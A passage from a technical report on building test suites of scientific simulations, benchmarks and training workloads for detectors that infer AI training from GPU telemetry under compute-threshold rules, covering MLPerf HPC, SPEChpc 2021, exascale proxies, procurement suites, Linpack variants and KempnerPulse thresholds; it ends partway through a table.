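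By 2026 the science group had begun a taxonomy of benchmarks and was studying particular workloads, according to MLCommons' *2026 Summary* (2026). It had not released a suite to replace MLPerf HPC. The consortium's general training suite is still active, and MLCommons (2026) announced its version 6.0 results in June, but the suite's newer tasks reflect commercial AI.

### How far the old tasks resemble current training

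CosmoFlow is very small by current standards. The layer sizes that Farrell and colleagues give add up to a few million weights at most. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025) describes two tasks from the general suite, a language model with 8 billion weights and an image generator with 11.9 billion. A model like CosmoFlow easily fits on one chip. Training a model with tens of billions of weights usually means spreading the weights themselves over many chips, which then have to exchange pieces of the model during every forward and backward pass.

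The type of network has changed as well. CosmoFlow and DeepCAM are convolutional, while most language models are transformers, in which large matrix multiplications account for most of the computation. Much of scientific machine learning has also moved to transformers. One example is the weather model Stormer, which the MLCommons science group studied in 2026. The group found that communication dominated Stormer's training at large scale, and that gradient accumulation helped most. With this technique, the chips process several batches before they combine gradients and update the weights, so they pause for these steps less often.

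Gargiulo and Kulp recorded gradient accumulation for all 17 of their language models. They set the number of batches so that every five-second recording held at least one complete cycle, including the optimiser update. A weather model tuned for a large machine might go longer than five seconds between updates. Many five-second windows would then contain no update, and a detector that depends on the power dip during updates could find nothing in them.

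The four MLPerf HPC tasks therefore vary in how well they represent scientific training in 2026. OpenFold comes closest, since AlphaFold2 uses attention, the core mechanism of transformers. CosmoFlow and DeepCAM are more useful as examples of training that often has to wait for data, which language-model training seldom does. To cover current large-scale scientific training, a suite should add a workload such as Stormer, and the suite's builders would have to standardize the inputs and settings themselves.

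### Simulations that contain machine learning

Many programs do some simulation and some training. *AI-coupled HPC Workflows* (2022) distinguishes three arrangements. A trained model can replace part or all of a simulation, usually because it is faster (machine learning "in" HPC). It can sit outside the simulation and select which simulations to run next ("out"). Or it can run alongside the simulation and exchange data with it ("about"). The survey *What Artificial Intelligence can do for High-Performance Computing systems?* (2026) reports much the same division from earlier work, and notes that the division describes where the AI sits in the workflow rather than what it is used for.

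These categories help a builder to cover the field, but they don't settle the label, because in each arrangement the model's weights may stay fixed or may change as the program runs. A technical label depends on exactly that. A better scheme for a detector suite has five labels:

| Label | Example | Technical label | Under a compute threshold | What to record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pure simulation | Climate code with no machine learning | Negative | Negative | Code, inputs, and a check that no model is loaded |
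| Simulation using a trained model | Fluid code in which a network replaces one slow step | Negative | Negative | Model size, share of time spent in the model, and a check that its weights stay fixed |
| Simulation that trains a model | Plasma code feeding a network on the same machine | Positive while weights change | Usually negative | Which chips trained and when, training compute, model size, purpose |
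| Scientific training below the threshold | DeepCAM, OpenFold | Positive | Negative | Training compute including earlier runs, model size, data, purpose |
| Training the rule targets | Very large language model | Positive | Positive | The same |

Simulations that train a model are the hardest to label, and several groups now run them at scale. In *The Artificial Scientist* (2025), a plasma simulation on the Frontier supercomputer sends its data straight to a program that trains a neural network on them. *The Recycler* (2026) extends this to several simulations feeding one model on the same machine. Neither writes the data to disk first, so the model can learn from far more data than the storage could hold. The simulation and the training run at the same time as parts of one job.

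Whether a detector flags such a job depends on which chips it monitors. In *Learning Where to Simulate* (2026), 56 copies of a simulation ran on ordinary processors while two A100 GPUs trained networks on the results for three to four and a half hours. A monitor on either GPU would record only an ordinary training run, while a power meter for the whole machine would record the simulation and training combined. The label has to match what the detector measures, so the builder should label each chip for a chip-level detector and the whole job for a facility meter.

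Other programs train only occasionally. *Autonomous atomistic-continuum coupling through uncertainty-aware active learning* (2026) replaces computationally demanding simulations of individual atoms with a statistical model and retrains the model with new results as the main simulation runs. The model is a Gaussian process, which predicts directly from stored data points and contains no neural network, and refitting it is mostly linear algebra. If this retraining counts as training, the windows that contain it are positive and the windows in between are negative. A suite should state whether "training" covers only neural networks or any fitting of a model to data, because a flag on a retraining window is an error under the first definition and correct under the second.

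Legitimate programs of this type also resemble deliberate evasion. Rahman and Tajdari tested a disguise that interleaves training with other work. Their original classifier detected it 34–36% of the time, while a version fitted to other disguises detected it every time. Gargiulo and Kulp tested a disguise in which weight updates took up about 1% of the recording. A detector hardened against such disguises will probably flag more simulations that train a small model on the side. Those flags would be technically correct, but nearly all of them would be policy false positives under a rule about very large models.

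### What telemetry can show about a run

Telemetry gives some information about compute, very little about model size, and almost none about purpose, the three facts that determine a policy label.

Multiplying the number of chips by the running time and the chip's peak speed gives an upper bound on the compute a run could have used. The largest of the CosmoFlow runs above used 451 V100-hours. At the V100's peak of about 1.25 × 10<sup>14</sup> low-precision operations a second, that is at most about 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, or 1/500,000 of the executive order's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. *ScaleFold* reports a full AlphaFold training run in under ten hours on 2,080 H100s, and the same calculation at the H100's 16-bit peak gives at most about 7 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. At that peak speed, a developer would need at least 28 million H100-hours to reach the threshold.

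The ceiling can clear a run but can't identify it as training, because a climate simulation that occupied 10,000 GPUs for four months would have the same ceiling as a very large training run. Developers can also split training across several cloud providers, which Rahman and Tajdari call compute structuring, so that each provider would see only a fraction that looks harmless. The record for a scientific training run therefore has to include the earlier runs that produced its starting weights.

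Memory use puts only a loose upper limit on model size, because memory has to hold the data and intermediate results as well as the weights. CosmoFlow's model is tiny, but its original data cubes, 512 cells on a side, took so much memory that the developers cut them into smaller ones. A verifier who estimated the model's size from memory use would greatly overestimate it.

The main obstacle is identifying a model's purpose. Tang and colleagues could usually identify the type of network from coarse telemetry, but a weather model and a language model can both be transformers, and with the same layer sizes and batch size they would do nearly the same arithmetic. Some rules depend on the difference. The executive order had a much lower threshold, 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and the upper bound on compute for the AlphaFold run is only just below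 that. Anyone checking that run would need to know what data it used, which they would have to learn from the operator's records or an inspection.

### Whether to count scientific training as a negative

The argument for counting a flag on a small training run as an error is that it leads to the same needless inspection. A hospital group fine-tuning a small model is disrupted as much as a group running an ocean model, and the inspector's visit is equally wasted. At a university, small training runs may well be more common than the hybrid simulations above. A suite that omits them, or counts flags on them as correct detections, will lead a regulator to greatly underestimate how many innocent users the scheme would disturb.

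However, a detector that reads only telemetry cannot tell permitted training from forbidden training with the same telemetry pattern. Penalising it for flagging DeepCAM encourages developers to build detectors that miss any training with DeepCAM's signature, which an evader could then imitate. Policy labels can also become outdated when the rules change. When the government rescinded the executive order in January 2025, every label based on its threshold lost its legal basis, but the technical labels for the same recordings stayed correct.

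The second argument is stronger for testing a detector, and the first is stronger for testing a whole enforcement scheme. A suite can serve both purposes if it reports the technical false-positive rate, separately reports the share of permitted training that was flagged, and publishes its labels so that others can recalculate the results under their own rules. The weight each label gets in any overall rate should depend on the mix of real work.

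The policy rate then measures the detector together with any later checks. In the invented example, suppose the verifier compares each flagged run's compute ceiling with the threshold, and this clears all the DeepCAM windows but no others. The errors fall from 210 to 20, and the rate under the rule falls from 21% to 2%. This works only if the verifier can also establish that the DeepCAM run is not part of something much larger.

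## Simulation codes and exascale proxy applications

A simulation with no machine learning in it is a negative under any rule, so simulations should supply much of a detector's test set. Supercomputing centres have already packaged many of them, because they need fixed workloads to compare machines before buying one. *An HPC Benchmark Survey and Taxonomy for Characterization* (Herten, Pearce and Guimarães, 2025) lists more than 180 individual benchmarks and 13 suites. They range from single routines to complete research codes. Proxy applications, which are small programs that imitate the main computation of a large code, fall in between.

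These collections were designed to measure how fast a machine finishes the work, so they mostly use short, repeatable runs with little disk access. A detector in use would have to classify jobs that run for hours, load data, save their state and sometimes leave GPUs idle, so anyone who borrows the programs for a detector benchmark will usually have to change how they run.

### SPEChpc 2021

SPEChpc 2021, a benchmark suite from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), contains nine scientific programs. Brunst, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2022), in *First Experiences in Performance Benchmarking with the New SPEChpc 2021 Suites*, ran them on four supercomputers. The last two columns below give the run times they measured for the largest workload on A100 GPUs.

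| Program | What it simulates | Workload sizes | 400 GPUs | 1,400 GPUs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LBM | Fluid flow | All four | 57 s | 22 s |
| SOMA | Polymers | Tiny, small | – | – |
| Tealeaf | Heat conduction | All four | 154 s | 73 s |
| Cloverleaf | Compressible gas | All four | 62 s | 20 s |
| Minisweep | Radiation transport | Tiny, small | – | – |
| POT3D | The Sun's magnetic field | All four | 200 s | 95 s |
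| SPH-EXA | Gas in astrophysics | Tiny, small | – | – |
| HPGMG-FV | Equations from cosmology and combustion | All four | 209 s | 133 s |
| miniWeather | Weather | All four | 60 s | 24 s |

These runs are too short for most detectors. Rahman and Tajdari's detector gives one verdict per 30-second window. On 1,400 GPUs, three of the six programs finish before filling a single window, and on 400 GPUs none fills more than six. SPEC aimed for about half an hour per program, but on an older cluster without GPUs. A suite builder can lengthen a run by adding time steps, which doesn't change its cycle. The longer runs don't produce official SPEC scores, but testing a detector doesn't require them.

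The workload sizes run from tiny, which needs at most 60 GB of memory and can run on one machine, to large, which needs up to 14.5 TB. Each size is a fixed problem, so adding GPUs leaves less work for each. The large size needs up to 36 GB per GPU on 400 GPUs, but only about 10 GB per GPU on 1,400. A detector that relies on peak memory use might therefore flag a program on 400 GPUs and pass it on 1,400. SPEC (2022) announced a search for programs for a suite in which the problem grows with the machine and the score is the work done in a fixed time. Such a suite would be better for testing detectors because every program would supply the same amount of telemetry, but about half of the current programs cannot scale this way.

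Brunst and colleagues profiled the programs on ordinary processors and found that memory speed limits most of them. Eight of the nine do all their floating-point arithmetic in 64-bit precision, and the ninth, SOMA, does nearly all of its arithmetic that way. A detector that can read counters for each precision could therefore avoid false positives on the entire suite using that evidence alone, but still flag scientific codes that use 32-bit arithmetic.

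Communication between processes took 8–30% of the time at the large size, similar to the 10–40% that Farrell and colleagues measured for scientific training. Much of it was all-reduce, as in training. SPEC left SOMA, Minisweep and SPH-EXA out of the two larger sizes partly because operations like all-reduce scale badly. Brunst and colleagues found that all-reduce plays a big role in five programs, including SOMA and SPH-EXA, so a suite that uses only the large size omits some of the communication most similar to training.

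All nine programs run on GPUs from several manufacturers. They use MPI, the standard library for passing messages between machines, and either OpenACC or OpenMP, which mark the loops that should run on the GPU. The choice of OpenACC or OpenMP and of compiler can matter more than the choice of program. On 1,050 V100 GPUs of the Summit supercomputer, miniWeather at the medium size took 27 seconds with OpenACC and one compiler, and 5,416 seconds with OpenMP and another. The GPUs presumably did very little for most of the slower run, so a suite has to specify the compiler along with the program.

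The latest version SPEC lists is 1.1.10, from October 2025, which mainly fixes bugs. The licence is free for non-profit and educational organisations, according to the forum post *SPEChpc 2021 benchmarks*. Herten and colleagues class SPEC's benchmarks as closed source, although licence holders receive the source code. Anyone repeating a published detector test with these benchmarks would also need a licence.

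### The exascale proxy applications

An exascale computer carries out at least 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second. The US Exascale Computing Project (ECP) prepared scientific software for such machines, and its proxy applications let chip designers study that software without handling millions of lines of code. In *Matrix Engines for High Performance Computing*, Domke, Vatai and colleagues (2020) studied eleven of the twelve programs in the first release, leaving out CANDLE. CANDLE is a deep learning program, so it doesn't belong among the negative examples in a detector test.

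Each of the eleven isolates one type of computation:

- AMG, miniFE and Nekbone solve large systems of equations iteratively, which usually means heavy memory traffic and frequent sums over all processes.
- CoMD calculates forces between atoms, and SW4lite sends seismic waves through a grid.
- SWFFT performs three-dimensional Fourier transforms, which require every process to exchange data with many others.
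- XSBench looks up nuclear data at scattered places in memory, and miniTRI searches a graph for triangles.
- miniAMR refines its grid in some regions as it runs, so the work per process changes.
- Laghos simulates compressible gas with a method that multiplies many matrices.
- MACSio only reads and writes files.

This variety helps identify what triggers a detector. If a detector flags SWFFT but not CoMD, the exchanges between processes are a likely cause. The proxies are less useful for estimating an overall false-positive rate, because a production code mixes several of these computations.

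Not every proxy has a current GPU version, and some have newer replacements. Pearce's project Benchpark keeps reproducible build and run instructions for several proxies, including Laghos and AMG2023. The user chooses the input, which determines how long the program runs. Testing a detector that reads a facility's power meter also requires programs that run on many machines at once, which are harder to find. In the survey by Herten and colleagues, 88 benchmarks are labeled "single-node" (a node is one machine in a cluster) and 52 are labeled "multi-node".

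### Suites for buying supercomputers

When a laboratory buys a supercomputer, it gives bidders a benchmark suite of programs that represent its users' work. Herten and colleagues found these suites to be among the best documented, and nearly all their programs run on GPUs. The suites are the best source of negatives in this section because they contain several complete research codes.

| Suite | Machine | Simulation and data analysis | Machine learning |
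| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CORAL-2 | Frontier and El Capitan, US | LAMMPS (molecules), QMCPACK (electrons), HACC (cosmology), E3SM (climate), VPIC (plasma) and many proxies | A deep-learning suite and machine-learning kernels |
| OLCF-6 | Discovery, Oak Ridge, US | LAMMPS, QMCPACK, MILC (particle physics), M-PSDNS (turbulence) | FORGE and Workflow |
| NERSC-10 | The successor to Perlmutter, US | Workflows for materials, particle physics, genomics and the cosmic microwave background | DeepCAM |
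| JUPITER | JUPITER, Jülich, Germany | 13 programs, including GROMACS (molecules), ICON (weather and climate) and Quantum ESPRESSO (electrons) | Megatron-LM, MMoCLIP and ResNet |

All four suites contain machine learning, so a benchmark builder cannot label any of them negative as a whole. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) describes two of its six benchmarks as model training. FORGE trains a language model on scientific papers, and Workflow trains a transformer on data from neutron experiments as the data arrive. OLCF specifies 257 billion training tokens for FORGE and reports 261,000 tokens a second on 128 nodes, so a full run would take more than 11 days, while the simulations in the suite take minutes. If somebody ran all six benchmarks once and labelled every window negative, nearly all the windows would come from FORGE, and a perfect detector would appear to have a false-positive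 rate close to 100%.

The suites differ most in scale. The application benchmarks for JUPITER usually run on 8 nodes with 4 GPUs each, and a second category uses 500–650 nodes, or up to 2,600 GPUs. The OLCF-6 simulations come in several sizes, from one node to nearly all of Frontier. A builder can therefore develop a test on one machine and repeat it on a large cluster with the same code.

OLCF designed its suite to reflect the programming methods and scientific fields that should account for more than 80% of the use of Discovery, its new supercomputer. Discovery will not arrive until 2028, according to insideHPC's *OLCF Issues Call for Mod/Sim Proposals for Next-Gen ‘Discovery’ Supercomputer* (2026). OLCF is still choosing which research codes to prepare for the machine, and has also invited codes that make only limited use of GPUs. The benchmarks leave out most of this less polished software.

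The rules of these suites also allow more variation than a detector test can accept. Bidders may replace mathematical libraries, change the number of nodes and, in the "optimized" category, rewrite much of the code as long as the results stay correct. Two runs of "the OLCF-6 LAMMPS benchmark" can therefore produce quite different telemetry. The builder of a detector suite should hold the code version, libraries and node count constant.

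### Five codes step by step

LAMMPS simulates the motion of atoms. One of the two problems in Hagerty and Asthagiri's *OLCF-6 LAMMPS Benchmark* is an explosive whose atoms can form and break bonds. At each time step, the program finds each atom's neighbours, estimates the strength of their bonds, repeatedly adjusts the electric charges until they balance, and then moves the atoms. Each GPU handles a block of space and exchanges data with neighbouring GPUs about the atoms near the block's edges.

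Hagerty and Asthagiri report throughput equivalent to 0.9–1.3 seconds per step on one to 9,261 nodes. This is close to the one-second training cycle that Kimpson and colleagues used, so on a facility's power meter the simulation could have the same period as a training run. It is unknown whether its power dips deeply enough to cause a false flag, because Hagerty and Asthagiri measured only speed. The correctness check compares energies at steps 0 and 100, and a 100-step run would last about two minutes. Their other problem, liquid water, also includes long-range forces and takes 1.8 seconds per step on one node and 4.5 seconds on 9,261.

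LAMMPS can also have slower repeating patterns, because it keeps a list of each atom's neighbours and rebuilds it only when atoms have moved far enough. In a run log from LI-PaRAD, a French computing laboratory, LAMMPS waits at least five steps before checking whether to rebuild the list. The log also lists the precision as "mixed", so the suite's builder has to record the precision of each LAMMPS build.

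MILC simulates quarks and the forces between them on a four-dimensional grid. OLCF's *The MILC Benchmark* covers the stage that generates configurations of the force field. Such codes rely on an iterative solver that combines each grid point with its neighbours, and memory speed usually limits the solver. With more nodes, each node has less of the grid to work on but relatively more edge data to exchange, so the program spends a larger share of its time waiting for the network. OLCF builds the program in 32-bit precision, so precision is not the easy clue for a detector that it is with SPEChpc.

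OLCF estimates that a standard 80-step sequence on Frontier would take 45 minutes on 64 nodes for one grid and 72 minutes on 144 nodes for a larger one, or about 34 and 54 seconds per step. Each step contains many solver iterations. A 30-second window would often contain no complete step, so the detector's result would depend mainly on the solver.

M-PSDNS simulates turbulence with Fourier transforms. A time step has two or four stages. At each stage, the program transforms the data into physical space, calculates how the flow acts on itself, and transforms the result back. Each stage needs six sets of one-dimensional transforms and four exchanges in which processes swap large blocks of data.

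With two stages, there are at least eight exchanges per step. A step on 4,096 nodes takes 15.7 seconds, so the exchanges are no more than about two seconds apart on average. OLCF runs the program in 32-bit precision by default, as most researchers do with the full code, and the program fills about two thirds of the GPU memory. M-PSDNS therefore resembles large-scale training in its low precision by scientific standards, its high and nearly constant memory use, and its alternation between computation and network communication. It is probably the hardest negative in the OLCF-6 suite for a power-based detector, though nobody has published a test of this.

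The pattern also depends on the size of the run. Communication takes 41% of each step on one node and 78% on 64 nodes. A builder would learn little from a single-node test about how M-PSDNS looks on a large cluster.

Like VASP and Quantum ESPRESSO, LSMS calculates the behaviour of electrons in a material from first principles. *Minos* (Jain, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recorded its power draw on an AMD MI300X GPU. Only matrix inversion runs on the GPU. The CPU runs the rest of the program while the GPU waits at about 170 watts, close to idle. The GPU therefore draws power in short bursts, some above its rated power, in a cycle that lasts tens of seconds.

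A five-second recording of LSMS could fall entirely between two bursts of GPU activity and look like an idle GPU, or it could catch a burst of the dense arithmetic that dominates neural networks. The false-positive rate could therefore depend heavily on when each recording starts, so suite builders should record many complete cycles. Other electronic-structure codes may keep the GPU much busier, so no single code can represent them all.

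miniWeather calculates the movement of air on a grid, with the same cycle of cell updates and edge exchanges as a climate code. It uses 64-bit arithmetic, needs little memory, and spends much of its time waiting for data from that memory. Brunst and colleagues found that this wait shrinks as nodes are added, because each node has less data to move. On ordinary processors, the average memory traffic per node fell from 202 GB a second on 4 nodes to 118 on 32.

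miniWeather has only 1,100 lines of code. A full weather model such as ICON also calculates radiation, clouds and the land surface, and often updates radiation less frequently than the wind. This adds slower cycles that miniWeather lacks. ICON is in the JUPITER suite, so a builder can use it directly and keep miniWeather for quick tests.

### What a proxy leaves out

M-PSDNS is itself a proxy for the research code PSDNS. According to OLCF, it leaves out the full code's ability to track particles and dissolved substances through the flow and to write very large output files, and it uses a different library to access the Fourier transforms. It keeps the Fourier transforms and communication, which determine the speed. Together with packing the data for transfer, these can take more than 96% of the running time.

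These changes affect telemetry more than speed. The proxy uses about 42 GB of the 64 GB available to each process, while the full code can use nearly 60 GB. A false-positive rate measured on M-PSDNS could therefore be too low for PSDNS if the detector relies on peak memory use, as Rahman and Tajdari's does. The proxy's lack of file output might instead make the measured rate too high, since long pauses for writing would make the full code's power draw less regular.

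Most benchmarks leave out file output. SPEC chose programs that spend little time on it, and OLCF's benchmark version of the MILC workflow drops the analysis stage, where reading and writing can limit the speed. Production jobs save checkpoints. OLCF requires its next machine to write one within a minute, so a single checkpoint could fill two of Rahman and Tajdari's windows. A two-minute benchmark may end before its first checkpoint. Running MACSio separately would show how a detector treats file output in general, but not how it treats a simulation that stops every half hour to write a checkpoint.

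Benchmark measurements often exclude start-up too. Domke and colleagues left it out of their profiles of the ECP proxies because it can take a considerable share of a run. In the MILC benchmark, the QUDA library first tries several settings to find the fastest, and OLCF is mainly interested in the speed after this tuning. But a detector would also be running during start-up, and Tang and colleagues found the first minute of a job harder to classify than the middle. A benchmark builder should therefore keep start-up in the recordings and label it as a separate phase.

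Another difference is how evenly the work is spread across GPUs. In *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data*, Cankur, Austin and colleagues studied 75,703 jobs on the A100 GPUs of the Perlmutter supercomputer in March 2025. In 12% of the four-GPU jobs, three of the GPUs were idle. Single-node jobs averaged about 55 minutes, and most larger jobs averaged about two hours. They discarded jobs shorter than three minutes as too short to analyse, which would have removed every SPEChpc run on 1,400 GPUs.

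They also measured how steadily each job used its GPUs. Among jobs that used only 64-bit arithmetic, the median score implies an average utilisation of about 40% of the job's own peak. For jobs that combined 32-bit arithmetic with tensor cores, the GPU's units for matrix multiplication, the implied average was about 75%. A well-tuned benchmark that keeps the GPU busy from start to finish may therefore look more like training than an ordinary simulation does, and a suite of such benchmarks could overstate the false-positive rate. Because using benchmarks can cause errors in either direction, a builder cannot correct for them with a simple safety margin.

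A proxy application's input matters as much as its code. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL, 2020) warns that proxy applications are not automatically good benchmarks. In its example, a particle simulation, each particle's energy determines which memory locations the program reads. The small test problem contained too many high-energy particles compared with the intended benchmark, so its memory traffic was unrepresentative. Running the first example supplied with a proxy may therefore produce a workload unlike real scientific work.

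### Matching speed and matching telemetry

Researchers have checked how well proxies represent their parent codes for predicting speed. Jain and colleagues cite work by Aaziz and colleagues on this question, and note that such comparisons use performance counters and leave out power. When they grouped 18 workloads by performance counters, the grouping did not hold for patterns of power draw, so programs that are similar by one measure can differ greatly by the other.

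A proxy predicts its parent code's speed well if the same part of the hardware limits both programs, for example if each spends 70% of its time waiting for memory. The order in which they compute and wait hardly affects the prediction. Suppose a parent code computes for 20 seconds and then waits for memory for 40, while its proxy alternates between the two every few milliseconds. If both spend the same total time on each, they would gain equally from faster memory. On a power meter that takes two samples a second, however, the parent would produce a slow wave and the proxy a nearly flat line. A detector that looks for periodic power swings might flag the parent and pass the proxy.

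Absolute resource use also matters. A smaller problem can preserve the balance between computation and memory traffic while using much less memory, and memory use is itself a detector feature. A proxy may therefore suit one kind of telemetry but not another.

The direct way to check a proxy application is to run it and its parent code on the same GPUs and compare the detector's scores window by window. If the two sets of scores have similar distributions, especially near the threshold, the proxy can supply extra runs with less effort. If they differ, the suite's builder has to use the parent. The check must be repeated for each detector, because two detectors can rely on different features of the same recording. No published study of a training detector includes this check.

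### How much scientific computing multiplies matrices

Matrix multiplication dominates the training of language models, so detectors are likely to wrongly flag simulations that do a lot of it. To measure how common such simulations are, Domke and colleagues profiled 77 benchmarks on Intel processors, including Linpack, the ECP proxies, a Japanese set of proxies and three older SPEC suites. Most of the programs outside the SPEC suites call standard mathematical libraries, so the researchers could time those calls. The SPEC programs contain their own routines, so the researchers inspected 598 compute-intensive places in the code by hand and found 14 with operations like matrix multiplication.

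Only ten of the 77 programs multiplied dense matrices or passed similar work to a library. These nine spent a measurable share of their time on the multiplication itself:

| Program | Field | Share of run time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linpack | Benchmark for ranking supercomputers | 77% |
| Laghos | Compressible gas | 41% |
| milc | Particle physics | 40% |
| dmilc | Particle physics | 36% |
| NTChem | Chemistry | 26% |
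| botsspar | Sparse equations | 19% |
| bt331 | Fluid flow | 14% |
| socorro | Materials | 10% |
| Nekbone | Fluid flow | 5% |

The average over all 77 programs is 3.5%, or about 2.5% without Linpack. A suite that draws simulations at random would therefore contain few that resemble training in their use of matrix arithmetic. If a detector relies on matrix arithmetic, its false flags would come mostly from a handful of programs, so a suite builder should deliberately include Laghos, NTChem and socorro.

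The two particle-physics entries are probably less worrying than their shares suggest. These calculations use 3×3 matrices, while a language model's matrices have thousands of rows and columns. With small matrices, the chip does few calculations for each number it fetches, which fits OLCF's description of this kind of solver as limited by memory speed. A counter that measures calculations per byte could distinguish these codes from language-model workloads.

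The shares would also change on a GPU. If matrix multiplication ran four times as fast and the rest of Laghos stayed the same, matrix multiplication's share of the runtime would drop from 41% to about 15%. Finding out which programs still stand out would require repeating the measurements on current GPUs.

Records from real machines suggest that matrix multiplication is common but usually takes up little of a program's running time. On the Japanese K computer, programs that probably contained a matrix-multiplication routine used 53% of the computing time in one year. The records don't show how much of that time was spent in the routine, so Domke and colleagues estimated it by choosing one proxy for each field of science. They concluded that even infinitely fast matrix units would have saved only about 7% of the computing time. For the mix of work at Argonne National Laboratory in the US,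 they estimated that units four times as fast would save 11.5%, which implies that matrix multiplication takes about 15% of the time. Most of that 15% comes from using Laghos to represent all of physics.

On Perlmutter, about 28% of jobs used the tensor cores. The largest group of these, 18% of all jobs, also used ordinary 64-bit arithmetic. Since an A100's tensor cores can also do 64-bit arithmetic, many of these jobs may be simulations that call a mathematical library. The data don't show whether this is so, because Cankur and colleagues did not label jobs as training or simulation. Still, a detector that treated any tensor-core activity as a sign of AI would risk flagging a large share of the machine's users.

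Not all training uses tensor cores heavily. On a V100, Domke and colleagues found that the language model BERT spent 51% of its training time on them and the image classifier ResNet-50 spent 16%. CosmoFlow spent 0.04%, because the software did not yet support tensor cores for three-dimensional data. A threshold high enough to pass every simulation might therefore miss some training, and lowering it to catch ResNet-50 could flag a simulation such as Laghos.

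Scientific codes may also start using the same low-precision arithmetic as AI. Domke and colleagues describe a method that splits 64-bit matrices into several 16-bit ones, multiplies these on the tensor cores and adds up the results to recover full precision. On the V100 this method reached at most about 1.1 trillion operations a second, compared with 7.2 trillion for ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, but it becomes more attractive on chips with much faster low-precision units. A chemistry code that used it would show heavy 16-bit tensor-core activity with no neural network involved, and testing a detector only on 64-bit simulations would miss this case.

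## Linpack, synthetic kernels and purpose-built hard cases

Linpack spends a much larger share of its time multiplying dense matrices than any simulation that Domke and colleagues profiled. That makes it a good test of whether a detector mistakes heavy matrix arithmetic for training, although hardly anyone runs it for its numerical results. Loops of a single GPU routine, and workloads designed so that their power draw rises and falls as it does in training, are useful for similar reasons. All of these help a suite builder find out what causes false positives, but not how often ordinary work would cause them.

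### Three benchmarks for ranking supercomputers

High-Performance Linpack (HPL), the current version of Linpack, solves a system of *n* equations in which every equation involves every unknown. The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers twice a year by how fast they do this. TOP500 (2026) requires entrants to use LU factorisation, which rewrites the matrix of coefficients as the product of two triangular matrices so that the unknowns are easy to compute one by one. This method takes about ⅔*n*<sup>3</sup> operations, all in 64-bit arithmetic.

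HPL works through the matrix in blocks of columns. It factorises one block, sends the result to the other processors, swaps some rows, and updates the rest of the matrix with a large matrix multiplication. The part left to update shrinks each time, so halfway through the columns, an update covers a quarter of the original area and seven eighths of the arithmetic is done.

HPL therefore alternates between dense arithmetic and communication, as training does, in a cycle that gradually shortens. A matrix that fills the 192 GB of a B200 GPU has about 155,000 rows. In *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems*, Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues (2026) measured about 36 trillion operations a second for 64-bit matrix multiplication on this GPU. At that speed, the run would take roughly 70 seconds, or two of Rahman and Tajdari's windows, and the first cycles would last about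 0.7 seconds with blocks of 512 columns.

On 10,000 such GPUs with a matrix that fills all their memory, the first cycles would be just as long, but the run would take almost two hours. Over five minutes near the start, the cycle period would be nearly constant and within the 0.6–3.3 second range that Kimpson and colleagues search for training. Well-tuned versions of HPL overlap communication with arithmetic, which could hide the dips in power, so only a measurement would show whether a facility meter raises a false alarm.

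The mixed-precision version, HPL-MxP, solves the same type of problem mostly in lower precision. Its *Rules* prescribe a lower-precision factorisation, which gives an approximate answer, and then an iterative method that corrects the answer to 64-bit accuracy. The factorisation is most of the work and runs on the tensor cores. El Capitan, the fastest US machine, reached 16.7 exaflops this way in June 2026, which IT-Online gives as 9.2 times its HPL score. The gain ranged from 3.6 times on LineShine, a Chinese machine without GPUs, to 24.4 times on SoftBank's CHIE-4. Lockwood explains in *HPL MxP* that some entrants began using 8-bit arithmetic in late 2025, which roughly doubles the score, and that the organisers then set a 16-bit minimum. Because precision affects the score this much, a detector suite should also specify which precision to use.

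HPL-MxP uses the same kind of arithmetic as training but doesn't train a model, so a flag on it is a technical false positive. Its cycle is harder to detect from outside than HPL's. If everything ran nine times as fast as in the calculation above, the first cycles would last less than a tenth of a second, too short to show up on a facility meter that averages over half-second intervals. HPL-MxP may therefore resemble training more closely than HPL does in the on-chip counter data, but less closely in the meter readings.

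The third benchmark, High-Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG), is much closer to an ordinary simulation. Each of its equations involves only one grid point and its neighbours, so nearly all the matrix entries are zero. Each iteration of the solver multiplies this sparse matrix by a vector, with the same edge exchanges and sums over all processors as in a simulation. The solver does very little arithmetic for each number it fetches, so the machine mostly waits for memory. LineShine leads both rankings, with 2.198 exaflops on HPL and 22.00 petaflops on HPCG, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). Its HPCG score is 1% of its HPL score, and El Capitan's HPCG score, 17.41 petaflops in TOP500's *HPCG* (2026), is also about 1% of its HPL score.

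A detector that flags HPL but not HPCG is probably responding to dense arithmetic. If it flags both, high utilisation or memory traffic may be enough to trigger it. A suite needs both benchmarks to distinguish these causes.

Neither result for HPL is much evidence about everyday science. Świrydowicz and colleagues profiled eleven applications and benchmarks and found that 64-bit matrix multiplication was the dominant computation in only one, presumably HPL itself. They estimate that such work makes up less than 10% of scientific computing. They work for AMD, which sells GPUs with strong 64-bit units and has an interest in this conclusion, but Domke and colleagues also found few programs with dense matrix operations. HPL should therefore have its own line in the results and very little weight in any overall rate.

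### How a simple rule would label them

The Kempner Institute, an AI research institute at Harvard, has a monitoring tool called KempnerPulse that sorts GPUs into 12 categories using hardware counters. The tool is meant to show people how well they are using their GPUs, but its thresholds are public and make a convenient example of a simple detector. They refer to streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the blocks into which a GPU groups its arithmetic units. Kempner Institute's *Workload Classification & Health States* gives the rules in order, and the first match decides the label. These are the ones that matter here:

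1. "Tensor-heavy compute": tensor cores active at least 50% of the time, SMs at least 60%. The stated interpretation is deep-learning training or large-scale inference.
2. "Tensor compute": tensor cores at least 15%, SMs at least 40%.
3. "FP64 / HPC compute": 64-bit units at least 20%, SMs at least 50%.
4. "Memory-bound": memory at least 50%, SMs below 50%.
5. "Compute-heavy": SMs at least 80%.

The labels below are predictions from these thresholds, since the institute does not report running the benchmarks.

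| Benchmark | Probable activity | Probable label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HPL on an H100 | 64-bit multiplication on tensor cores | Tensor-heavy compute |
| HPL on a B200 | 64-bit multiplication on ordinary units | FP64 / HPC compute |
| HPL-MxP on either | 16-bit multiplication on tensor cores | Tensor-heavy compute until the correction stage |
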